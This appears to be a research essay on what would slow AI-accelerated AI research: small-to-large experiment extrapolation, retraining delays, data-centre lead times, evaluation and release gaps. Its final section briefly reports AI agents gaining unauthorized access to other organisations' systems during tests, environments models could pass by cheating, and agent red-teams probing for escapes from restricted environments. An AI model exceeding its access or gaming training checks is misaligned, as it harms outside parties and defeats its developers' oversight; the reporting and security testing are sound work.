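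All the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are self-reported, and both companies benefit from looking productive. That makes Anthropic's failure to find a sustained doubling more persuasive than its 52-fold speed-up. But that result is evidence about 2026 systems, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's larger speed-ups are for AI that no longer needs people to direct it.

### Whether small experiments predict large runs

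Researchers can avoid slow experiments if they can use small, fast ones to predict what will work in a large model. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) name two main obstacles to rapid software progress: fixed compute for experiments and the time needed to train each new model. They argue that better algorithms could ease the compute limit. If training efficiency doubles every six months, as they estimate, then after a year the same chips can run four times as many experiments at a given level of performance.

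That helps only if researchers can still learn something about new models from experiments at the old level. Some methods work better in small models than in large ones. Suppose a method saves 30% of the compute in a run of 1e20 FLOP, and the saving shrinks by five percentage points with every tenfold increase in scale. At 1e26 FLOP, the method saves nothing. Researchers can detect such a trend by testing at several sizes, but the larger tests are slow. A test with 1% of the compute of a 1e27 FLOP run takes 100,000 chips about three days. With a tenth of those chips, it takes about a month.

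Research on batch sizes shows how uncertain extrapolation can be. Schaipp's refit showed that leaving out the largest experiments can cut the recommended batch size for a large run by more than half. That error may matter little, since batch size barely affected the final loss in Merrill and colleagues' tests, though loss is an imperfect guide to how useful a model is.

Small models are least informative about tasks they cannot do. If a small model succeeds at a long programming task once in a thousand attempts, each pass-or-fail result gives about a hundredth of a bit of information. To compare two ways of teaching that task, a researcher needs a model that succeeds more often, which may be close in size to the largest available.

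Forethought offers a reason for optimism. The most important experiments may be those close in size to the largest training runs, and companies can't run more of these than before because the largest runs have grown as fast as the supply of compute. Software has kept improving anyway, which suggests that a fixed number of large experiments need not stop progress. It doesn't show that progress could become 25 times faster with the same number, since each large experiment would then have to support 25 times as much progress.

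In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one contributor suggests that AI researchers could plan for a smaller final training run, of about 1e25 FLOP, and do many experiments close to that size. A run of that size takes about three days on 100,000 chips, so a company could do 30 in three months, one after another. The contributor estimates that this would give up about three orders of magnitude of training compute, or roughly five years of growth at the recent fourfold annual rate. Better algorithms would have to make up that difference for the smaller model to match a larger one.

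AI researchers might also learn to predict which small-scale results will hold up at large scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest training AI systems to forecast the results of experiments before they run, and companies could use their records of past experiments for this training. But those records contain no large-scale results for a genuinely new method, so someone still has to run the large experiment.

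## Retraining each generation when AI does the research

When AI systems discover a better training algorithm, a developer has to train a new model with it to get a more capable system, and a large training run takes about three months. This delay is an obstacle to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software yields better AI researchers, and progress accelerates without extra chips. If AI researchers double the efficiency of training in January but the next model isn't ready until April, they work no faster in February and March than before.

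Eth and Davidson concluded that retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. Davidson estimated the delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought published it as a rough research note and warned that it was less confident in the methods and conclusions.

### One doubling in six

Davidson measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. If this number, N, is low, progress accelerates quickly. When he ignores retraining, his median estimate of N is about 5, but he thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

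He then divides the development of each new AI into two steps, improving the software and training a model with it. To double the overall pace, the developer has to complete each step in half the time. Five doublings of software make the research twice as fast. The developer could use a sixth to train a more capable model with the same arithmetic, but instead uses it to train an equally capable model with half the arithmetic, which takes half the time. N therefore rises from 5 to 6.

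In equations of this kind, progress becomes infinite after a finite time:

time to infinity = N × starting doubling time / ln 2

Real progress would hit some limit first, but the formula is convenient for comparing cases. If software doubles every month at the start, the time is 7.2 months when N is 5 and 8.7 months when N is 6. This matches Davidson's estimate that acceleration takes about 20% longer. In his most aggressive case, N rises from 1 to 2, and the time doubles from 1.4 to 2.9 months.

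Davidson assumes for simplicity that the two steps happen one after the other, although researchers can keep working while a model trains. This overlap saves some time, but the AI systems doing research during the training run are still from the previous generation.

### If automation arrives suddenly

Davidson also built two simple spreadsheet models of an explosion, one with retraining and one without. Both begin just after a developer has used 1e29 FLOP over 100 days to train an AI that can do all AI research. By then, software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, with efficiency doubling roughly every month. In the model with retraining, half of the compute from that first run goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the AI further. In the model without it, better algorithms make the AI more productive immediately.

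| N | Starting doubling time (months) | Months to infinity without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long. Most of the delay comes early on. In Davidson's worked example, algorithms become four times as efficient in the first 60 days, but the training done before then used less efficient ones. The AI's total effective training compute therefore rises only from 1e29 to 1.6e29 FLOP, making the AI 1.6 times as productive instead of four times. The total reaches 2.5e29 FLOP after 100 days and 1.3e30 after 200. The last figure is a 13-fold gain, but Davidson describes it as hundredfold in the note's text,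 so the exact numbers may not be reliable.

Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or improvements that need no retraining are large. The 4.6-month case is an exception, but it combines a low N with a starting pace more than twice as fast as in the other cases, and it requires unusually good returns to research. If software doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research, and AI research grows in proportion to software, then N = r/(r − 1). An N of 1.5 therefore requires an r of 3, but Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 0.5 to 2 when the supply of chips is fixed.

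The spreadsheet may make retraining look easier than it would be, because it assumes the developer keeps training the same AI and benefits every day. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the earlier study of data movement, has made a version in which each new model starts from scratch. By Davidson's numbers, a new model started on day 60 with the fourfold better algorithms and half of the compute would need 50 days just to match the original AI. By then, further training would have made the original more than 2.5 times as productive.

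Davidson's even split of compute is also a guess. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites research that found most R&D compute goes to producing data and internal research, not to final training runs. If retraining gets less than half of the compute, better algorithms would take longer to improve the AI. Some guesses put data generation at around 20% of compute, and a developer has to produce at least some of that data before starting the training run that uses it.

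### Why one estimate is 20% and the other threefold

In Davidson's theoretical analysis, training runs shorten gradually as software progress speeds up, so a 100-day run takes only about ten days once software is improving ten times as fast, and retraining adds little. The spreadsheet assumes that the last run still took 100 days even though software is already improving ten times as fast. That assumption makes sense if automation arrives too suddenly for developers to shorten their runs in advance. With a 30-day first run, retraining roughly doubles the time to infinity instead of tripling it.

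So far, developers have mostly used better algorithms to make models more capable rather than to shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson expect this to change during an intelligence explosion, when a model that takes months to train would be outdated by the time it was finished.

The 1/g formula for the best run length gives an idea of when the change might come. A three-month run stays below the best length until algorithms improve more than about three times as fast as in the 2025 calculation. If software doubles every month, the best length is about six weeks. This is closer to Davidson's 30-day case than to ten days or 100, which suggests retraining would roughly double the length of an explosion. But the formula gives only the most cost-effective length, and a developer in a race might pay extra for a shorter run.

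### Whether runs can keep getting shorter

Davidson's sixth doubling halves the training time only if training time falls in proportion to the computation required. He notes that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training cannot be spread over enough chips.

At first, efficiency gains are easy to convert into shorter runs, because a run with half the arithmetic takes half the time on the same chips. But by the scaling used earlier, the largest run that chips can handle efficiently shrinks with the square of its duration. Davidson's 1e29 FLOP in 100 days is already too much for ordinary H100 systems to handle efficiently. With fast links between all the chips, the same computing power could stay efficient in runs as short as about three weeks. Halving the run again would take more than one doubling of efficiency. If it took two, N would rise from 5 to 7 instead of 6, and the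 explosion would take 40% longer than without retraining.

An algorithm that needs fewer optimizer steps reduces even the unavoidable waiting between steps, but one that only uses less compute per step does not. Using less compute per step also does little to shorten reinforcement learning when each attempt takes hours. Eth and Davidson wrote in 2025 that this later stage of training was still far shorter than pretraining but might become longer and more important.

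A developer can also divide an efficiency gain between speed and capability. In Eth and Davidson's example, algorithms become 30 times as efficient, and the developer makes the run three times shorter while using the remaining tenfold gain for a larger model. If every run is shorter than the last by the same proportion, any number of runs fits into a limited time:

total training time = length of first run / (1 − k)

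Here k is the length of each run as a share of the one before. With a first run of two months, the runs take 20 months in total if k is 0.9 and 8 months if k is 0.75. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that runs might not keep getting shorter, because the developer may need all the efficiency gains to keep progress accelerating.

A minimum run length changes this result. With k at 0.75 and no minimum, the first eight runs take about 216 days, and any number of later runs fit into the next 24. If each run must take at least a week, only three more fit into those 24 days.

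### What follows from a minimum generation time

Ord (2026) examines this problem in general in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He defines the generation time as the time one pass through the feedback loop takes, from one AI to its improved successor. He proves that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if both the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite and the improvements add up to an unlimited amount.

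If each generation takes at least a week, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total improvement by that date is also finite, even if improvements grow enormously from one generation to the next. Many economic models of an explosion leave out this limit because they treat progress as continuous, as if every improvement immediately helped to produce the next one.

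Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and he expects training time to reach a minimum. If each generation then improved capability by the same percentage, capability would settle into very fast but steady exponential growth until it neared a limit.

This rules out infinity but not extremely rapid progress. Suppose run number n takes 60/n days, so the first run takes 60 days, the second 30 and the third 20. The sum of these times grows without limit, so Ord's first condition fails, yet the developer would finish 100 runs in just over ten months, with the last taking about 14 hours. Similarly, if each generation took a week and doubled capability, capability would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks. Forecasters therefore also need to know how much each generation improves on the last, which depends on research and compute as well as training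 time.

Ord suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These reports would also show whether training runs were getting shorter as software progress sped up, an assumption behind Davidson's 20% estimate.

### Improvements that need no new model

A developer can improve an AI system in some ways without a long training run. It can write better instructions for a model, give it better tools, or build better scaffolding, the software around a model that divides up tasks and feeds results back to it. It can also fine-tune an existing model briefly for a particular job, or quantize it, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs faster or more cheaply. Eth and Davidson add that developers might find new ways to modify parts of an existing model,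 or even design AI systems explicitly instead of training them, though explicit design would reverse a decades-long trend in the field.

Davidson thinks his version without retraining suits many of these methods, so his faster figures would apply if such methods produced most of the progress. These methods may have been important in the past. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after pretraining were worth as much as a threefold increase in training compute each year. Better training algorithms were worth a 2.8-fold increase. By that estimate, about half of software progress came after pretraining. However, this half includes fine-tuning, which now often involves long reinforcement-learning runs.

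Ord doubts that the quickest methods could sustain an explosion by themselves. An AI can redesign its scaffolding in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out soon if the underlying model never changes. Gains from quantization seem likely to run out too, since a developer can reduce the precision of a model's numbers only so far before the model gets worse.

Running AI researchers more efficiently also speeds up research by less than the efficiency gain. If a developer can run twice as many copies of its AI researcher on the same chips, progress is only 1.23 times as fast under Forethought's earlier formula for research speed, with λ at 0.6. If each copy thinks twice as fast instead, progress is 1.41 times as fast. These methods could provide some progress while the developer waits for its next model, but there is little evidence that they could replace that model.

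### Whether progress would accelerate at all

Retraining can delay an explosion only if the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to cause one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, with no growth in human labour or compute, progress would accelerate only if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper puts the actual gain per point at about 9% since coding agents became available, based on speed-ups that AI engineers report, though the gain seems to be rising. Engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, in which case the true gain is lower.

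Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a general reason to expect obstacles to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. If a shortage of human-made data makes every step take 50% longer, each step can still be shorter than the one before. This reasoning applies to retraining only if training time shrinks along with research time. Suppose training always takes three months, while research takes 12 months for the first generation and then six, three and 1.5 months for the next three. Training's share of each generation's total time rises from 20% to 67%, and no generation can take less than three months.

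The same article describes a more serious problem, which is that some algorithms work better in models trained with more compute. Software might therefore improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. Forethought estimates that this would halve r and could very plausibly block an explosion. Davidson's median N of 5 corresponds to an r of 1.25, and halving that gives 0.625, which is below 1, the level at which progress stops accelerating.

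Shortening training runs could make this problem worse. When a developer uses an efficiency gain to halve training time on the same chips, each model also gets half as much physical compute. Algorithms that need large training runs would then become less useful with every generation.

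## The time it takes to turn money into compute

A developer can get more compute by buying more chips, but the chips arrive some time after it spends the money. The lead time, which is the delay between deciding to build something and being able to use it, can be several years for the largest purchases. Forecasting compute from spending therefore requires an estimate of the lead time.

Finished chips can't compute until someone installs and powers them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The equivalent of about 16 million were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six. Counting every chip sold as running would therefore overestimate working compute by 25% to 67%.

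### Larger purchases take longer

In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long an AI company has to wait at different levels of investment:

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
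| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

Small purchases of compute are quick because someone else has already built the hardware. A company can rent enough chips for a run of about 1e24 FLOP within days. Companies that need tens of thousands of chips usually buy them, and Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s. Housing hundreds of thousands of chips often requires a new building.

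A company spending $300 billion might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made only one to two million H100s in 2024, so someone would have to build more factories. Even upgrading an existing factory means waiting 12 to 18 months for the machines. New US factories built between 2010 and 2020 took about 2.5 years to construct, not counting permits.

These estimates are rough, especially for the largest sites. Epoch AI gives two to three years for a very large data centre in its table but one to three years in its explanation. It estimates a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion site.

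### When a delay becomes a slowdown

A long lead time does not by itself slow the growth of compute. If a company doubles its orders every year and each order takes three years to fill, its compute still doubles every year, three years behind the spending. Growth slows while lead times are getting longer, and it slows much more if the company waits for the results of one expansion before ordering the next.

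AI companies often have to buy computing capacity before they know how much customers will want, and buying too much cuts into their margins, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much, so Epoch AI thinks investors will prefer to expand in tenfold steps, with a decision after each. (It doubts the result of GATE, an economic model in which the best policy is to invest $25 trillion immediately.) Each decision has to wait until the new hardware is running and products that use it are earning money, so the expansions have to happen one after another.

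Epoch AI's rule is that each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to the lead time. The lead time rises from about zero at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion, which is four tenfold increases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

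It may seem odd that the rule produces a five-year delay, since a trillion dollars is only 1.8 tenfold increases above $15 billion. Epoch AI explains that the delays accumulate but does not show its arithmetic. This calculation gives about the same answer:

1. At the old pace, OpenAI needs 5.3 expansions of 2.2-fold each, at one a year.
2. Each expansion has to wait for the one before, and takes longer by the extra lead time at its scale.
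3. The extra lead time rises from zero to 1.8 years, so it averages 0.9 years.
4. Over 5.3 expansions, the delay adds up to almost five years.

If investors didn't wait for results and OpenAI kept placing orders, the delay would be only 1.8 years, which is the extra lead time on the last order. So more than half of the predicted delay comes from investors' caution.

Later in the same article, Epoch AI treats its estimate as eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and adds that four months is plausible. The same calculation would give a delay of 3.2 years at eight months per tenfold increase and 1.6 years at four.

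### How builders shorten the wait

xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* describes the best-known exception to these lead times. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was told that its Colossus data centre would take 24 months and built it in 122 days. The company also claims to have doubled the site to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. In Epoch AI's list of the largest sites, those two sizes are 168 days apart, so xAI may have paused between phases or needed extra time to get the new chips running.

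Larger sites have taken longer. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, enough for around a million US homes, ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. Some of these times are projections. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, so the range leaves out the time a company spends finding a site and arranging power.

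A company can start using a large site before it is finished, because builders open such sites in phases. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) covers seven US sites planned for OpenAI. Construction at the one in Shackelford County, Texas, began in the third quarter of 2025, and the developer planned to hand over the first of ten buildings in late 2026, two years before the whole site was projected to be finished. Investors can also get evidence about returns from the early buildings while work on the others continues. At least three of the seven sites will have their own gas plants to avoid the queue for a grid connection, which probably saves time but costs more.

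Developers can start applying for permits before they have funding. They can also spread a project over several sites. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic's expansion uses five new data centres from developers who bring their own land, permits and access to power, so work can go on at all five at once.

Anthropic's financing for this expansion is evidence that investors don't wait for returns. When Anthropic announced the $50 billion plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders then committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and about $15.2 billion for the data centres, before construction had started. They are paying out the chip loan in about 16 stages, each of which depends on hardware arriving rather than on profits from the previous batch.

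But Anthropic's case may not be typical. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of these chips, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on the part of the chip loan without this protection and 5.75% on most of the rest. The Information describes capital as the industry's main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* adds that investment by five large technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth will depend more on lenders.

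Fast schedules also slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that xAI's second site, Colossus 2, would pass one gigawatt in February 2026 and Stargate's Abilene site in July. In April, Colossus 2 had about as much computing power as Abilene got from 0.6 gigawatts, and as of June, the second half of Abilene's chips were not due until November. Both sites had probably passed a gigawatt by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 946 megawatts for the computing equipment at Colossus 2 and 824 at Abilene, and a site's total power is typically about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment.

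### Compute growth in 2026

Growth at the leading companies did not slow in the first year after Epoch AI's forecast. If each tenfold increase adds a year of lead time, the calculation above implies that OpenAI's compute would have grown about twofold in that year, instead of 2.2-fold. But by Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The largest sites also grew faster than before, doubling every seven months, whereas *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months for leading systems.

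The world's supply of chips has grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic can still grow their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of the original Colossus site, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. A company with enough money can avoid waiting for construction this way, but only by using compute that would otherwise go to someone else. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's working AI compute, close to their share at the end of 2025, and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples,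 they will have about 80% within five years.

After that, they could expand their compute only about as fast as the world's supply grows. To keep quadrupling it, they would need the industry's investment, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. The lead-time forecast may therefore still come true, but later than predicted, because the longest delays, for new chip factories, matter most once there is little existing compute left to rent.

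Construction plans suggest slower growth at the largest sites. As of June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to set a record for compute at a single site in July, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. It expected the next record in October 2027, and Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. From July 2026 to January 2028, the record would double about every ten months instead of every seven, though companies could still announce or speed up other projects.

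### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

To estimate the effect on AI systems' time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Their model has two parts:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

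growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of compute for experiments

The constant γ sets how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. The second equation comes from Jones's model of research, with compute for experiments in place of researchers. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

In this model, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than in a simple extrapolation. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone comes later, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after compute growth slows. For example, if growth fell to a quarter of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive three years late, and one due at the start of 2030 would arrive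 six years late.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. Time horizon rose roughly as a power law of compute, as the model requires, but levelled off somewhat at the high end. They consider this evidence limited. When they accounted for the levelling-off, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

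The long delays depend heavily on the assumption that only compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, when compute grows more slowly, models get less training and algorithms also improve more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which would mean that better algorithms provide almost half of the growth in time horizons. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate, halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 26% rather than 50%.

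Adding human researchers to the model changes little. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%. AI researchers could change the result much more, since their numbers might grow far faster. In the model with researchers, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year.

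Whitfill and colleagues state that their main model assumes a software intelligence explosion will not happen. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues that a compute shortage may well not prevent one. However, AI systems doing research also need chips to run on, and the formula probably overstates how far extra labour can replace experiments. The seven-year figure is best read as a forecast for a world where AI does not greatly speed up its own development.

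OpenAI's projection probably already reflects how quickly the company expects to build and pay for data centres, so adding Epoch AI's five-year delay to these seven years would count some of the same delay twice. Whitfill and colleagues do leave out the time needed for experiments and training, because they model new compute as improving AI systems immediately.

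## Testing before release and feedback from use

After training a model, a developer still has to test it, fix any problems and release it, often to a small group first. The developer then watches how people use the model and applies what it learns to the next one. More chips speed up some of this work, but much of it waits for people or for events outside the company.

How much testing delays transformative AI depends on who needs to use the model. Customers can't use a model until it is released, so testing before release also delays any effect on the wider economy. An AI company can use the model for its own research earlier, and release tests delay that research only if the company requires them before internal use.

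### Which stages can overlap

| Stage | Can overlap with | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and safety tests | Later training, using unfinished versions | The finished model, for final checks |
| Fixes | Tests of other behaviour | A test that reveals the problem |
| Limited release | Work on safeguards for wider release | Tests of the permitted uses |
| Observation of use | Development of the next model | Customers, and sometimes the results of their projects |
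| Data for the next model | That model's pretraining, if the data goes into post-training | Observations from use |

Outside testers worked on unfinished versions of OpenAI's o1 reasoning models from early August to mid-September 2024, according to OpenAI's system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. Early testing gives the developer more time to respond, but a fix changes the model, so someone has to test it again. Suppose each round of tests takes a week and each fix takes two weeks. Three fixes, with one round of tests before the first fix and another after each fix, take ten weeks. If extra chips cut each round of tests to a day, the total is still more than six weeks.

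A developer can release a model for some uses while it works on safeguards for others. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company planned to release GPT-6 Astra widely but at first give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Measurement can also continue after release. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI was still changing Astra's published evaluation scores after the model came out.

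### Why evaluation takes longer as models improve

When a model can work on a task for weeks, evaluators may need weeks to find out whether it can finish. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark developed with METR, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, coding autonomously for weeks at a time. As in reinforcement learning, more chips don't shorten an attempt, and evaluators have to wait again each time they test a new version after a fix.

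Measuring time horizons also requires human reference times. METR hires skilled people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. In the original study, people had to stop after eight hours, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re.

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But only five of those 31 have measured human times, and only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

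More compute does little to fix this. Epoch AI reports that METR ran each model about eight times on each task. Running a model 8,000 times per task would measure its success rate on those five long tasks very precisely, but would provide little information about other long tasks. If a model could reliably do half of all long tasks and none of the rest, its score on a random five would have a standard error of 22 percentage points, however many attempts it made.

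Errors in the human times matter as well. In a March analysis, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for them could lower the 50% time horizons of the best models by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. At a doubling time of four months, a 30% reduction equals about two months of progress and a 60% reduction about five.

Evaluators can time people on tasks before the model exists, so this work need not delay a release. But timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 160 hours, or about four working weeks, would require around seven years of skilled labour, and some of those people will fail the task. Evaluators would also have to start early, because if horizons double every four months, they grow from 16 hours to 160 in a little over a year.

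A developer can release a model without knowing its time horizon, so a poor measurement then delays only outsiders' understanding of the model. Slow evaluation limits research more seriously, because researchers comparing training methods have to wait for the results.

### From the end of training to release

OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022 and released the model about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023) describes six months of work to make the model safer and more aligned (more likely to behave as its developers intend). In the launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI attributes the results to lessons from adversarial testing and from ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore spent much of those seven months improving the model as well as testing it.

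In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because GPT-4's six months included alignment work and the figure for o3 covers only testers' access. But *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times had eight sources, who described less thorough testing with fewer resources. OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors, so the shorter tests are weak evidence that evaluation had become faster.

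In 2026, concern about models' hacking abilities lengthened some of the gaps again. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on techtrenches.dev. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result. Some of those four months may have been training time, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview was still under way in February.

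OpenAI slowed Astra's development on 7 August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model about four weeks later, on 3 September. That interval starts with the decision to slow down, so it is not the full gap between training and release. OpenAI halted the rollout of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

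The gap has ranged from perhaps weeks to seven months, with no steady trend. It seems to depend more on how worried a developer is and how close its competitors are than on how long the tests take to run.

### How slow projects produce frequent releases

New models take the lead much more often than one might expect from these gaps. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's analysis of which model ranked first on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months.

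Several companies can release models this often while each project takes much longer, because the projects overlap. At a steady pace,

projects under way = releases per year × years per project

If a new leader appears every seven weeks and each takes a year to develop, seven or eight such projects must be under way at any time. Starting more projects makes releases more frequent but doesn't shorten any single project.

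Overlap between projects also delays the use of feedback. Suppose a company starts a one-year project every four months. When its first model comes out, the second is eight months into development and the third is four months in. Developers can still change the later stages of both, but the fourth model is the first they can plan after the first model's release, and it comes out a year later. So although the company releases three models a year, feedback that must be incorporated from the start of a project takes a year to affect a released model.

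Frequent releases can therefore hide a delay earlier in development. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, had decided by late October to postpone pretraining of a new base model, and released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Customers would notice the postponement only when the later model arrived.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work in 2026 to improve security and alignment. Some of the stoppages came after their AI agents gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during tests.

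| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to the environments used for reinforcement learning | About a month |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, during the summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, after the July disclosures | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks |
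| OpenAI, in September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first stopped research workloads that could run code or reach the internet, then examined each one to decide whether it could safely resume. Smaller-scale training and other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026). By 1 September, the largest run had restarted, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

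OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of its new safeguards, takes about 20% as much compute as the model use being monitored. A company can make up for that by buying more chips. But engineers also had to isolate networks and rebuild testing environments, and OpenAI acknowledged that this had delayed frontier research.

Human review was a bottleneck at Anthropic even before the July disclosures. The company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge each one that the automatic checks flagged. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. Buying chips would have made the backlog worse if the company had used them to generate more environments.

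Security work also took people away from other projects. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer. After the July disclosures, the company paused cyber evaluations and training. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, although some environments still needed manual review.

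AI can speed up this kind of testing. During its September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, after repairs. Checking the repairs may take longer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, had still not verified OpenAI's fixes in late October.

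OpenAI's two pauses together stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for about 25 of the 72 days from 21 July to 1 October. The delay to future models is probably shorter, because other research continued.

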